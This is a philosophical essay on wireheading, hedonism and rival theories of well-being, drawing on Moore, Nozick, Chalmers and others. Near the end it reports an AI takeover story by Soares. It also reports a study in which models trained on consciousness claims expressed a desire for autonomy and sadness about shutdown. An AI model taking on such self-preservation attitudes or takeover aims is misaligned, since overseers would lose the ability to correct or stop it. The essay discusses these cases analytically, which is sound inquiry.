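The verdict changes if the pill also rewrites her desires. Suppose that after taking it, her only desire is to feel good, and it has a strength of 100. She gets everything she wants, so she has 100 units of well-being. If the theory counts whatever desires she has at the time, the pill has made her better off than the laboratory did. Giving her the pill secretly would frustrate her desire to be left as she was, but decades of satisfied desires could outweigh that.

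A desire theorist might count only the desires the scientist had before she took the pill. But people's desires also change in ordinary ways. A boy who wants to be a soldier may grow up to love music, and it would be strange to say that his life as a musician is going badly because he never joined the army. The theorist needs a way to distinguish changes like his from the scientist's.

Counting only earlier desires also doesn't solve the problem of minds that never wanted anything else. The planner could design her hundred stimulated minds to want only their own sensations. All their desires would then be satisfied, which isn't true of any of the ten ordinary people. She could even create minds that feel no pleasure and want only for a certain stone to stay where it is. Forethought raises a less extreme possibility, in which people engineer their own preferences and their children's so that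 they are content with mediocre lives.

Yudkowsky can object to the drugged tea on other grounds. He cares whether people reach their situation through their own efforts or through somebody's manipulation, even if they never notice. This gives him a reason to stop anyone from rewriting the scientist's desires, but it does not show that she is badly off afterwards.

### What people would want on reflection

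The usual fix is to count only idealised desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly and calmly. This works well for the woman with the electrode in her thalamus, who at times begged people to limit her access to the current. If she had thought about it calmly, with the current off and knowing fully what it was doing to her, she would very probably have wanted the limit.

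The case of a wirehead who has no such regrets is less clear. The scientist may reject the pill if she reflects before taking it, but be glad she took it if she reflects afterwards. Idealisation does not settle when she should reflect.

It is also unclear what she has to know. If she has never felt the wire's effect, she does not know the main point in its favour. But feeling it might change her desires by force instead of informing them, much as it might corrupt Mill's competent judges.

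A mind designed to want only stimulation could learn everything about music and friendship and remain indifferent, because nothing it cares about depends on them. A theorist who insisted that anyone who reflected properly would come to want friends would be using the value of friendship to decide what counts as proper reflection, and the mind's own desires would hardly matter.

There is also little reason to expect everyone to reach the same answer. Grace suggests that even one person might end up with different values depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and the friends who favour experience machines might come to agree, but he says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people's values would reliably converge.

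If they did not converge, an idealised desire theory would imply that the experience machine is good for Carlsmith's friends and bad for Yudkowsky. That may be right. But anyone who thinks the friends would be missing something, even if they chose the machine after full reflection, must hold that truth or friendship is good for people whether or not they want it.

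## Truth, beauty and complexity as good in themselves

Some philosophers think that Carlsmith's friends would be missing something in the experience machine even if they wanted nothing else. In *Value Theory*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014) calls theories "perfectionist" if they value human excellences such as knowledge, difficult achievements and moral virtue, either instead of pleasure or alongside it. Perfectionists think these things are good for people whether or not they want them.

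Hurka gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. A hedonist who considers only Freud's own good has to call this a mistake if the drugs would have given him a better balance of pleasure over pain. A desire theorist says that thinking clearly was better for Freud because he preferred it. A perfectionist can say that Freud wanted to think clearly because doing so was better for him, and that he would have lost something by taking the drugs even if he had begged for them.

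Knowledge can be good for the person who has it, but a beautiful or complex thing that nobody sees, like the lone Vermeer, can at most make the world better.

### True belief, understanding and contact with reality

People who value truth may have different things in mind, since a person can have a true belief with very little understanding. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, borrows an example from David Bourget. A woman learns from a reliable source that the sun is about 1,300,000 times bigger than the earth. Later she hears that this is like the difference between a basketball and an apple seed. She has no new evidence, but she now grasps what she already believed. Bourget thinks that grasping a fact takes a conscious experience that represents it. Kriegel finds this too loose, because someone who believes the weather is nice doesn't grasp this any better by also hoping it is. He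 suggests that the experience must make it seem to her that she is aware of the thing that makes her belief true.

A person can also understand something false. A student may know exactly how the planets move in Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, although no planet moves that way. The mathematician in the tank has a valid proof but is wrong about where she is and whether her colleagues exist. She has truth and understanding in mathematics, but she lacks what Carlsmith calls contact with reality.

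Carlsmith thinks a simulated world need not be a delusion. If there is simulated milk in the simulated fridge, a person who believes there is milk there may be right, and a detailed enough simulation of a friend might be conscious. To isolate what he cares about, he imagines a machine whose occupant is alone and is wrong even about the simulation. A physicist there works happily on a theory of her world, but the machine sends her reports of eclipses that its own physics would not produce and data from a particle collider that never ran. It also makes her reason badly, so her theory is nonsense even on her own assumptions. Her husband is the equivalent of a cardboard cut-out and disappears when she looks away.

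The physicist wants to know how the world works, and enjoying the search is not a substitute for knowing. Carlsmith compares her to someone reading about ancient Rome who is offered a more entertaining false history and a button that will make him believe it. He can refuse simply because he wants to know what happened, without first proving that knowing will raise his well-being.

Carlsmith argues that it is reasonable to care about contact with reality for its own sake, and that many scientists, religious believers and friends already do. He doesn't think everyone should. One of his friends would happily enter an experience machine once the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith is glad for him to have the chance. If contact with reality is good only for people who care about it, a desire theory can explain its value. Carlsmith's examples don't show the further claim a perfectionist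 needs, that being deceived also makes a physicist worse off when she would rather not know the truth.

Carlsmith also wonders how much contact with reality anyone has. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge may have no idea what milk is at the level of quantum physics. But this doubt does little to strengthen the case for the machine. A person can know where the milk is without knowing everything about it, and the deluded physicist doesn't know even that much about her own world.

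### Trivial truths and painful truths

If truth is good in itself, it seems a person could improve their life by counting the grains of sand on a beach or memorising a telephone directory. Perfectionists usually reply that some knowledge is worth far more than the rest. According to Hurka, many of them think the most valuable knowledge covers a wide range of times, places and objects and explains many other things a person knows. On this view, the law of gravitation is worth more than the number of grains on a beach because it explains the tides, the orbits of moons and the path of a thrown ball.

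Hurka finds the same pattern in achievement. Writers on the subject often prefer goals that extend over many years or people and require a person to reach many smaller goals first. He also thinks knowledge and achievement are alike, because a person's mind fits the world when she knows something, and she makes the world fit a goal in her mind when she achieves something. People in the experience machine mostly lack both knowledge and achievement.

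The reply makes trivial truths nearly worthless, which seems right, but it also makes truth only part of what is valuable about knowledge. Ptolemy's astronomy also accounted for many observations, even though it was false. A perfectionist has to say that a theory is worth little unless it is both true and explanatory.

Painful truths raise a different problem. Suppose a widow finds letters showing that her husband was unfaithful for thirty years. They explain a good deal about her marriage and make her miserable. Her case counts against the view that truth outweighs any amount of pain, but few people who value truth have to hold that view. Hurka doubts such claims in general, because whatever makes pleasure good at all also seems to make it good enough to outweigh some amount of another good. If the widow's daughter had found the letters first, a perfectionist could therefore have told her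 to burn them, while regretting that her mother would never know the truth.

She still has to compare the knowledge with the misery, and Sidgwick would ask what scale she is using. Hurka agrees that a numerical ranking of two goods depends on arbitrary units. If a unit of knowledge is worth two units of pleasure, then a unit a quarter as large is worth only half a unit of pleasure, and knowledge looks like the lesser good. He thinks we can still compare goods practically, by asking which of them most people should spend more of their time on. That comparison is useful for planning a career, but it gives her little help with the letters.

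### Beauty with nobody to see it

Sidgwick saw no point in producing beauty that nobody could contemplate. He argued that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds.

In 1903 Moore replied by describing two worlds. One contains everything we most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, arranged so that each adds to the beauty of the whole. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has lived or could ever live in either world, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should produce it instead of the ugly one if we could do nothing better with our time.

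Moore needed only a small difference in value to refute Sidgwick, because if the beautiful world is better at all, something other than the experience of sentient beings is good. Moore accepted that in practice we should almost always put people first, and that the beautiful world would be even better with people there to enjoy it.

Moore's example is less clear than it looks, because we have to picture the two worlds to compare them. He tells us to imagine that nobody sees the filth, but anyone who tries pictures it and feels some disgust. They may also find it hard to believe that no one will ever visit.

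Moore's account of beauty makes the difficulty worse. He suggested that a thing is beautiful if admiring it is good in itself. Calling the empty world beautiful then means that it would be good for someone to admire it. But a meal's deliciousness is no reason to cook it if no one can ever eat it, and Moore doesn't explain why beauty is different.

Even in 1903, Moore thought that a beautiful object without an observer had comparatively little value. In *Ethics* (1912), he no longer granted it even that, holding that nothing is good in itself unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. This brought him closer to Sidgwick about empty worlds but did not make him a hedonist, since he could still say that enjoying a real sunset is better than getting the same amount of pleasure from a wire.

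### Wholes worth more than their parts

Moore could say this because of his principle of organic unities, under which an enjoyed sunset can be worth more than the value of the sunset plus the value of the enjoyment. He thought that being conscious of something often has little value, but that being conscious of something beautiful can have a great deal.

The emotion and the perception have to fit each other. Moore imagines a person who has the emotion appropriate to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but isn't aware of any notes, and another who hears every note but none of the melody or harmony. He thinks neither experience has much value. A wire that produced the thrill of the symphony in silence would leave its user in the same position as the first person.

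Truth can also be part of such a whole. Moore compares three people who admire equally beautiful landscapes. The first sees a real landscape and knows it is real. The second imagines one without believing in it, as people do when they read a novel. The third believes in a landscape that doesn't exist. Moore thinks all three have something very good, but that a true belief makes the experience much better and a false one makes it worse. If the person who only imagines the landscape has 10 units of value, the one who sees it might have 20 and the deluded one 6.

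True belief may be worth hardly anything on its own and still account for most of the difference between 6 and 20. This explains the problem of trivial truths better than simply listing truth as a good, because knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach doesn't complete any valuable whole.

To test the idea, Moore describes what is in effect an experience machine, about seventy years before Nozick's. One person spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company imaginable, but none of it is real. Moore thinks a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company existed, partly because the company would be good in its own right, and partly because the false belief itself makes the universe worse. To isolate the effect of the false belief, he imagines a case in which an admirable person exists but is only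 an exact likeness of the one somebody loves and believes in. A woman whose husband had been secretly swapped for a perfect duplicate would be in this position. There are as many admirable people as she thinks, but Moore still finds her situation less satisfactory than if her belief were true.

Many people will agree with Moore about the duplicate. Hedonists can explain this agreement the way Fanciullo explains the preference for Adam over Bill, as a habit formed in a world where deception usually ends badly. Moore offers them no further argument. He says the decision must rest on our judgement once we have put the question clearly.

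Even if Moore is right, the deluded person's 6 units still have some value, and four people with such delusions would have 24 units in total, more than the one who sees a real landscape. Whether Moore can avoid this depends partly on how the principle works. He held that a part keeps the same value wherever it occurs and that any extra value belongs to the whole. Jonathan Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to say that the part's own value can change with its context, because he sees a link between values and reasons.

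Hurka notes that both accounts can give the same total value to any situation, though one may fit a particular case better. When a criminal deserves his punishment, it seems right to feel sombre about it, which suggests that his pain is still bad as pain even though justice is good. By contrast, some philosophers think that a sadist's pleasure has no value. If pleasure can lose its value like this, a critic of wireheading could say that pleasure has no value when it isn't about anything, so a trillion wireheads would be worth no more than one. On Moore's account, she would have to say that pleasure has no value even in the best life, and that all the value lies in the combination. Either claim would let her deny that more wireheads add more value, but both are hard to believe of a simple pleasure like a warm bath.

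### Nozick's theory of value

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that things have value because of their structure. He called this structure "organic unity", though Moore's principle of that name concerns how values combine. In Nozick's sense, a thing has a high degree of organic unity if it brings very different elements into a close order. Increasing either the diversity or the order raises the degree of unity if the other stays the same. A heap of rubbish therefore has little organic unity because it lacks order, as does a blank wall because it lacks diversity.

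Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) presents Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. People rank paintings higher when they unite varied forms, colours and themes. They prefer scientific theories that explain varied data, which is why they rate Newton's theory above Kepler's. They rank human beings, whose billions of specialised cells form one working body, above worms. Nozick concludes that organic unity is the main thing these rankings have in common. He doesn't claim that only organic unity has value, and pleasure might have value too. He would have been more than happy for organic unity to explain 90% of the differences in value, and thought 60% would be a good start.

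On this theory the man in Niven's armchair has lost a great deal, because one unvarying sensation has replaced everything his mind used to hold together. Utilitronium also has little value, because it is the same everywhere. Nozick can also explain how a wirehead can lose so much without feeling it. He developed the theory to show what immoral people lose by being immoral. He wrote that "not all penalties are felt," and argued that immoral people have less valuable lives without knowing it.

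The evidence for the theory is thin. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that Nozick cites writers on art, biology and science who agree with him but doesn't survey those fields or answer writers who disagree. Its author prefers films with simple stories that raise many questions, and doubts that people's lives are equal in how well they unify diverse elements. If organic unity measured the worth of a life, the life of a woman with one friend and a quiet job would be worth less than a busy diplomat's, a conclusion he rejects. He finds it obvious that pleasure is good, but can't say why diversity in order should be, except that it fits our other judgements.

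Hurka describes similar attempts by G. W. F. Hegel and F. H. Bradley to explain all human excellences by unity in diversity. The idea suits knowledge, since a good theory connects many facts and connects a mind to the world, but it suits pain less well. When a man has a toothache, his life may be as varied and orderly as it was the day before, so something else must explain why the toothache is bad.

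Other perfectionists say that people do well when they develop what is most fundamental in human nature. Aristotle thought this was reason, Marx productive and cooperative work, and Nietzsche the will to power. Hurka concludes that the most plausible perfectionist theories probably have to accept several separate goods, with organic unity as one of them.

### What counts as complex

Nozick never defined organic unity precisely. People who say complexity is good in itself need a precise definition even more, because the obvious one gives absurd results. Three files, each a million bits long, illustrate the problem. The first contains only zeros, the second records a million coin tosses, and the third is a very short novel of 125,000 characters at eight bits each.

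One common measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would print the file. For the zeros, a single line saying "print 0 a million times" is enough. The novel needs a longer program, but English has many patterns, so a good compression program might reduce it to about 250,000 bits. The coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern, so the shortest program has to contain practically the whole file. By this measure the coin tosses are the most complex of the three, and a planner who wanted as much complexity as possible would replace the contents of every library with random noise.

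In 1988 the American physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a computer needs to produce the file from its shortest description. The zeros take few steps because there is little to work out. The coin tosses also take few, because the program already contains them and only has to print them. The novel should take far more if its shortest description is something like a compact account of the language, people and history that produced it, from which the computer would have to work out the text. Vidal and Delahaye are referring to this measure when they write of computational history.

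Depth explains why someone who values complexity might dislike utilitronium. Once a computer has produced one copy of a novel, printing a million more takes almost no further computation, so a million copies are hardly deeper than one. In the same way, a galaxy of identical happy minds would be hardly deeper than one of them.

But a thing can have great depth and no apparent value. Suppose a computer starts with a simple cloud of dust, applies a few simple laws a trillion times, and records where each grain ends up. If there is no faster way to compute the result, the record is very deep, yet it may look like noise and nobody would be sorry to lose it. Depth is also hard to use in practice, because no general method can find the shortest description of a file.

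The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd tried to separate pattern from accident with a measure called effective complexity, which is the length of a short description of a thing's regularities, leaving out its random details. The zeros have one simple regularity. The coin tosses have hardly any, since "a million fair tosses" covers everything general about them. The novel has more, including the rules of English, the author's habits of style, and characters who behave consistently. The dust scores low because a few laws and a starting point are enough to describe it.

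However, somebody has to decide which details are random. A reader treats the misprints in a novel as accidents, while a historian of printing may use them to work out which press produced the book. The measure also doesn't identify what is good, since a country's tax code probably has more regularities than a fine short poem.

Nozick's examples suggest that people value simple principles that govern varied material, rather than complexity as such. Newton's theory is better than a long list of separate rules because it explains the same facts with less. A measure that rewarded only the length of a description would rank the theory below the list.

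### The interesting

Complexity may matter to people mainly because it holds their attention. The philosopher Lorraine Besser (2023) argues in *The Interesting and the Pleasant* that interesting experiences are good in themselves for the person who has them, and that being interesting is different from being pleasant.

Besser describes two readers of a biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid is enthralled, compares the events with those in his novels, and plans to read all ten current biographies. Anna has to force herself to finish and remembers only that he left his daughter behind. Both read the same book, so the interest must lie in the experience, which depends on what each woman brings to it. Besser describes the feeling of interest as a state of cognitive arousal, in which parts of the mind that were at rest start to work.

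An experience can be both interesting and unpleasant. Besser's examples are coming across a snake on a path and reading about the young women who followed the murderer Charles Manson. The discomfort is part of what makes these experiences interesting. She calls them good because people who have them can tell from the inside that they are worth having, which is similar to the usual reason for calling pleasure good.

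Hedonists can count interesting experiences as pleasures in two ways. Bramble can say that an interesting experience contains a pleasant feeling that people fail to notice. Heathwood can say that any experience a person wants for its own sake is a pleasure. Besser replies that psychologists and economists use "pleasure" for feelings of positive affect, and that people may overlook a source of value if philosophers classify it as pleasure. These are good reasons for keeping two words, but they don't show that Bramble is wrong about what the experiences have in common. Besser's examples are stronger evidence, since a person frightened by a snake seems to get something other than pleasure, even if she also gets a little pleasure.

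Besser also welcomes cases that look like objections to her view. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who spends his life counting blades of grass. If he really finds it interesting, she thinks it is good for him to that extent. She says the same of being able to take an interest in the trees outside while a dentist drills her teeth. She is more doubtful about someone who clicks through internet memes, because that person may be looking for interest without finding it.

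The interesting gives people a reason to avoid a life of blank pleasure, because nothing in such a life engages the mind. But it gives them no reason to avoid the tank, where Carlsmith's physicist finds her false eclipses fascinating, because Besser's theory gives that fascination full value. Like van der Deijl, Besser adds a good that exists only in experience, whereas Moore's true beliefs and Hurka's achievements also require something outside it.

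### Intricate cruelty

Cruelty can be complicated, well informed and, to some people, fascinating. Hurka asks whether someone who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people might be using reason as much as someone who helps them, and whether a person might unify his life around evil ends as easily as around good ones. Nozick considered the Nazi concentration camps, which were highly organised. If organisation is good in itself, the camps seem to have been better in one respect than a less organised massacre.

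Nozick answered that the camps were organised but were not organic unities in his sense, because their purpose was to destroy organic unity. He also thought of disvalue as a force opposed to value, not just the absence of value. But good projects can aim at destruction too. The campaign that wiped out smallpox was a large, orderly effort to destroy an organism. Nozick can reply that it protected far more organic unity than it destroyed, but then he is judging the campaign by its results, and its internal order no longer determines whether it was good.

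Hurka's perfectionist has a simpler answer, because he accepts moral virtue as a separate good. Virtue means having the right attitude to other good and bad things, so it is good to be glad of someone's happiness and evil to try to destroy it. The planner of a massacre may show real intelligence, but his malice and his victims' suffering are so bad that the intelligence hardly matters. Besser similarly says that when people enjoy reading the gory details of Manson's murders, their interest is good for them in one way, though it may be bad for them in other ways or morally wrong.

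Some people will deny that cruelty has even this much value. They can adopt Dancy's view that a good thing may lose its value in a bad context, and say that skill used to commit murder is worth nothing. Hedonists cannot easily make this objection, because their theory implies that, if the victim suffers equally, the situation is better when the torturer enjoys his work than when he feels nothing.

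## Sentient life as the ground of value

A massacre is terrible because its victims can suffer and have lives to lose. People who reject wireheading often start from a thought like this and say they value sentient life itself, not just the pleasure in it. That claim can mean several things, some of which hedonists also believe.

### What valuing sentience can mean

The claim that sentient life is the ground of value can mean that only sentient beings can be well or badly off. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, asks whether your houseplant has a life worth living, and whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. These questions seem misplaced, and Lee argues that this is because plants and companies aren't conscious. A hedonist can agree, since only conscious beings feel pleasure. She can even accept Lee's further claim that every conscious being has some level of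 well-being, because he allows that for some beings the level may always be zero.

A stronger claim is that nothing has value unless some mind experiences it. Hedonists accept this because pleasures are experiences. Yudkowsky accepts it as well, but he thinks that for a discovery to have value, someone must enjoy it and it must be real. The claim implies that Moore's beautiful world with nobody in it has no value, but it doesn't settle whether pleasure is the only thing worth experiencing.

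Hedonists have to reject the claim that the existence of sentient life is good in itself. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar claim about individual lives. Lennon quotes him in *The Value of Cognitive Experience* as saying that when we set aside the good and bad elements of experience, what remains is "emphatically positive". Suppose a man's life contains 3 units of pleasure and 5 of pain. A hedonist gives it a value of −2. If experience itself adds 4 units, the total is 2 and his life is worth living.

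This has an odd result for a creature that feels one mild pain and nothing else. If the pain is worth −1, the creature's life is worth 3, and it is lucky to exist. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies discusses such a case, taken from Lee, and finds the result implausible. He thinks it would be awesome that consciousness had emerged in the creature's world, but better for the creature not to be conscious. Sentience might therefore make the world better without being good for the sentient creature, much as the Vermeer's beauty isn't good for the painting.

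Neither version helps much against wireheading. If every conscious mind adds 4 units to the value of the world, the planner's hundred stimulated minds are worth 1,400 units instead of 1,000, and her ten ordinary people are worth 120 instead of 80. The bonus increases the stimulated minds' advantage because there are more of them.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

To find out whether consciousness matters apart from pleasure, we need a case of consciousness without pleasure. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They can still have goals, such as advancing science or helping their neighbours, which they pursue because they judge them important. The man in Niven's armchair is the reverse, as he has only pleasure.

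The Vulcans Chalmers discusses are conscious but have no good or bad feelings, so they are sentient in the broad sense of the word but not the narrow one. He asks whether they have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake in moral decisions.

Chalmers tests whose lives matter by imagining a runaway trolley that will kill whoever is on the track. He would let it kill five zombies, imaginary beings who resemble us as closely as possible but have no experience, to save one conscious human. He is unsure whether one conscious chicken matters more than a planet of zombies, and in practice would kill the chicken to be safe. He has no such doubts about Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain. He wouldn't kill five of them to save one ordinary human, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive.

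If Chalmers is right, hedonism is false. A Vulcan's life contains no pleasure, so hedonism implies that she loses nothing by dying. It also implies that, unless her death affects someone who has feelings, making someone's journey slightly more pleasant would be enough reason to kill her.

Chalmers also argues from people who feel very little. Suppose most people's feelings vary between −10 and 10, while a placid woman's vary between −0.1 and 0.1. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is strange that losing that last tenth of a unit of feeling would make her matter hardly at all. If she matters only a hundredth as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than excitable ones, a view Chalmers also calls monstrous. A hedonist can reply that everyone's pleasure counts equally and the placid woman has less of it. But a hedonist who can save either a placid person or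 an excitable one, when both can expect more pleasure than pain, still has to save the excitable one.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) mentions the possibility that consciousness always involves good or bad feeling, which would make Vulcans impossible. Chalmers answers that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of feeling include a neutral state. It doesn't strictly follow that a whole life could be neutral, but it is hard to see what would prevent it.

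### The reply from affective sentientists

Affective sentientists hold that a being has moral status only if it can feel positively or negatively about things. The basic reason, given by McClelland (2026) in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, is that it is hard to see how our actions could benefit or harm a Vulcan who experiences nothing as good or bad.

Smithies's explanation for Chalmers's intuitions is that Vulcans might be worth preserving because others value them, without mattering for their own sake. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a commute, though neither has moral status. This explanation fits the commute case better than the trolley case, since Chalmers would let a man die to save five Vulcans, but few people would do so to save five paintings.

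Smithies also describes the Blob, an alien that drifts along the ocean floor. It has sensations and simple thoughts, such as "that is red", but it can't move itself and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Smithies thinks nothing we do can benefit or harm it. A Vulcan seems different because she has projects, so he needs a further argument.

1. A being can be well or badly off only if it desires some things for their own sake.
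2. Such a desire always gives the being some reason to act.
3. Merely being disposed to do something gives no reason to do it.
4. What turns a disposition into a desire that gives reasons is a tendency to feel attracted or averse to something.
5. Vulcans never feel attracted or averse to anything.
6. So Vulcans can't be well or badly off.

Step 3 rests on an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning the radios on gives him no satisfaction. The state explains why he does this, but doesn't make it sensible. Smithies thinks a Vulcan scientist is in the same position when doing science.

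Chalmers can object that she believes her research is important, while Quinn's man has no view about radios. Smithies replies that a belief about value gives her no reason to act beyond the reasons that support the belief. But if she is working on a malaria vaccine, the children it would save give her a reason to carry on, whether or not she feels anything about them. That makes her unlike Quinn's man, though it doesn't show that the vaccine would be good *for her*, so Smithies may still be right about her well-being.

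Perfectionists can reject step 1. On their view, a Vulcan who understands physics may have a good life even if she neither wants nor enjoys it. The Blob is a harder case for them, because they may have to say that its life gets slightly better each time it notices something red.

Even if Smithies's argument succeeds, it does not establish hedonism, because it concerns who can be well or badly off, not what makes them so. A mother could not have a stake in her son's life if she were unable to feel anything, but her stake is in his life and not only in her own feelings. Smithies himself regards the experience machine as a compelling objection to the view that only experience affects well-being.

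### Losing the ability to think

To test the value of cognitive experience, meaning the experience of thinking and understanding, Lennon imagines that you suddenly lose all of it at a dinner with close friends. You still taste the wine, hear voices and behave as before, but you no longer experience getting the jokes or following the conversation. Lennon thinks your well-being drops sharply, though not to zero.

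Lennon rejects the idea that conscious thought is good in itself. He imagines a coma patient whose only experience is of random numbers running through her head. She neither likes nor dislikes them, and they don't seem to do her any good. He also mentions patients with chronic pain who had part of their frontal lobes disconnected. They reported that the pain was still there but they had stopped worrying about it. Losing those worried thoughts seems to have made them better off.

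Lennon's own explanation is that thought gives us more things to enjoy and want. A person with only sensations can like the taste of a wine, but she can't be pleased that it was a present from a grateful student. She also can't care about a friend for his own sake, because that requires understanding that he has wishes of his own. Lennon says a hedonist can accept all this.

The case challenges hedonism only if the total amount of pleasure stays the same. Suppose that at a dinner with friends, the conversation gave you 6 units of pleasure and the food 4. You lose the conversation, but a wire makes the food so delicious that you still have 10. A hedonist has to say that you are as well off as before. Anyone who thinks you are worse off values understanding your friends for more than the pleasure it brings. That judgment is evidence against hedonism, but it may not convince hedonists, who may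 doubt that a dinner with such wonderful food would be worse.

### What sentience leaves out

The man in Niven's armchair is conscious and feels wonderful, so he has moral status according to both Chalmers and Smithies. Utilitronium could contain far more sentient minds than any human civilisation. Anyone who wants to exclude such futures must therefore require more than sentience.

She might require activity. That would exclude the man in the armchair, but not the man who turns on radios or Olds's rats, which were extremely active at their levers. The activity would have to serve some purpose that the agent has reason to care about.

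She might require variety, which would exclude a galaxy of identical blissful minds. But Lennon describes another coma patient, who sees a random series of coloured objects and takes no interest in them. This patient's experience is varied but not worth much. Requiring variety also wouldn't exclude the woman in the tank, who can have as much of it as she likes.

The tank fails only if sentient beings also need contact with a world outside their own minds, for example by knowing real people and affecting what happens to them. Someone who requires all of this can reject the armchair, the utilitronium and the tank. She still has no objection to Emilsson's Leona and Link, who work, go through varied states and have an accurate picture of their surroundings, though she may not need one. But her objections to the other cases depend on purpose, variety and contact with reality, which she has to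 defend separately from sentience.

These other goods may need sentience in turn. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares tells a story about an engineer who isn't worried about AI because he values complexity. An AI without feelings then kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets talk alike, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but they have no audience.

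### An AI that cares about sentient life

Some people in AI have proposed building machines that care about sentient life. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the idea with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks there is a case that an AI that cares about sentient life will be easier to build than one that cares about human life alone.

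1. The AI will itself be sentient.
2. Minds model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, because this is efficient.
3. Modelling others in this way produces empathy, as in the empathy people have for animals.
4. So a sentient AI can more easily come to care about sentient beings in general than about humans alone.

Step 1 is uncertain. McClelland writes that researchers disagree about how to test an AI for consciousness, whether a conscious AI is possible, and even how uncertain we should be. An AI might also be conscious in the way a Vulcan is, with no pain of its own to use as a model for ours.

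Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, offer some evidence about step 2. They made three language models assert that they were conscious, then had them rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. The average rating for animals rose from 4.0 to 7.5 and for chatbots from 2.4 to 7.0, while the average for humans stayed close to 7. So making a model claim to be conscious does affect how it rates the minds of others. But the average for technological devices also rose, from 1.9 to 6.8, which suggests that the models were not good at picking out sentient things.

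Step 3 is weaker, because knowing what someone feels is different from caring about it. A torturer needs a good model of his victim's pain. Sutskever admits that one might think people's empathy for animals is too small, and a powerful AI might care about us no more than we care about chickens. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, speculates that a sentient superintelligence would give fewer rights and resources to less sentient beings and put its own needs before ours. There are hints that a model that regards itself as conscious may also want things for itself. In an experiment by Chua and colleagues, described in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), models trained on text claiming consciousness began to express a desire for autonomy and sadness about being shut down, although they stayed cooperative in practical tasks.

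Patel objected that even if Sutskever's plan worked, most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them. If there were 8 billion people and a trillion sentient AIs, an AI that cared equally about each would give less than 1% of its concern to humans. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued it single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". He said he would like some limit on how powerful such systems can become.

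The numbers matter even more if AIs are easier to make happy than people are. An AI that wanted as much happy sentient life as possible would choose the planner's hundred stimulated minds over the ten ordinary people. If it was also wrong about which machines are sentient, it might favor machines that feel nothing over people.

Under a more cautious rule, the AI would protect the sentient beings that already exist and help them live as they wish. It could not replace the ten people with a hundred stimulated minds, but it would give a wire to anyone who wanted one. The rule would also have to limit who may create new minds, because an AI that copied itself a billion times would have a billion more existing beings to protect.

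## Would people give up reality for pleasure?

Nobody knows how many people would choose wireheading if they could. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that could make a person in a tank believe she had written a great novel. Most people say they would refuse it, and for decades many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. Since about 2010, researchers have changed details of the scenario and got very different answers.

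### Nozick's argument

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) tries to rule out reasons for refusing the machine that have nothing to do with reality. Every two years, the user leaves the tank for a few minutes or hours to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. While she is in the tank, she thinks everything is really happening. Other people can have machines too, so she doesn't need to stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, she enters for life, and the machines come from friendly, trustworthy aliens.

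Nozick suggests that people refuse because they want to do things and not just seem to do them, because they want to be a certain sort of person, and because they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build. He then imagines machines that supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine could make the user brave and kind before she enters the tank. A result machine could produce whatever effects she would have had on the world. Nozick still finds these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

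The argument against hedonism goes roughly as follows.

1. Most people would refuse the machine, although it offers them more pleasure than their own lives.
2. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why so many people value it is that it is good for them.
4. So something besides pleasure is probably good for people.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* argues for this version over a strict proof, which would fail because people can widely value something without everyone having to value it. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone indifferent to money isn't necessarily making a mistake. An argument to the best explanation supports its conclusion only until someone finds a better explanation, and most of the surveys test for one at step 2.

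### How many people refuse

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 71% refused when given a shorter version. Philosophers answer similarly. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,642 philosophers answered a question about the machine. About 13% said they would enter or leaned that way, 77% said they would not, and the rest gave another answer.

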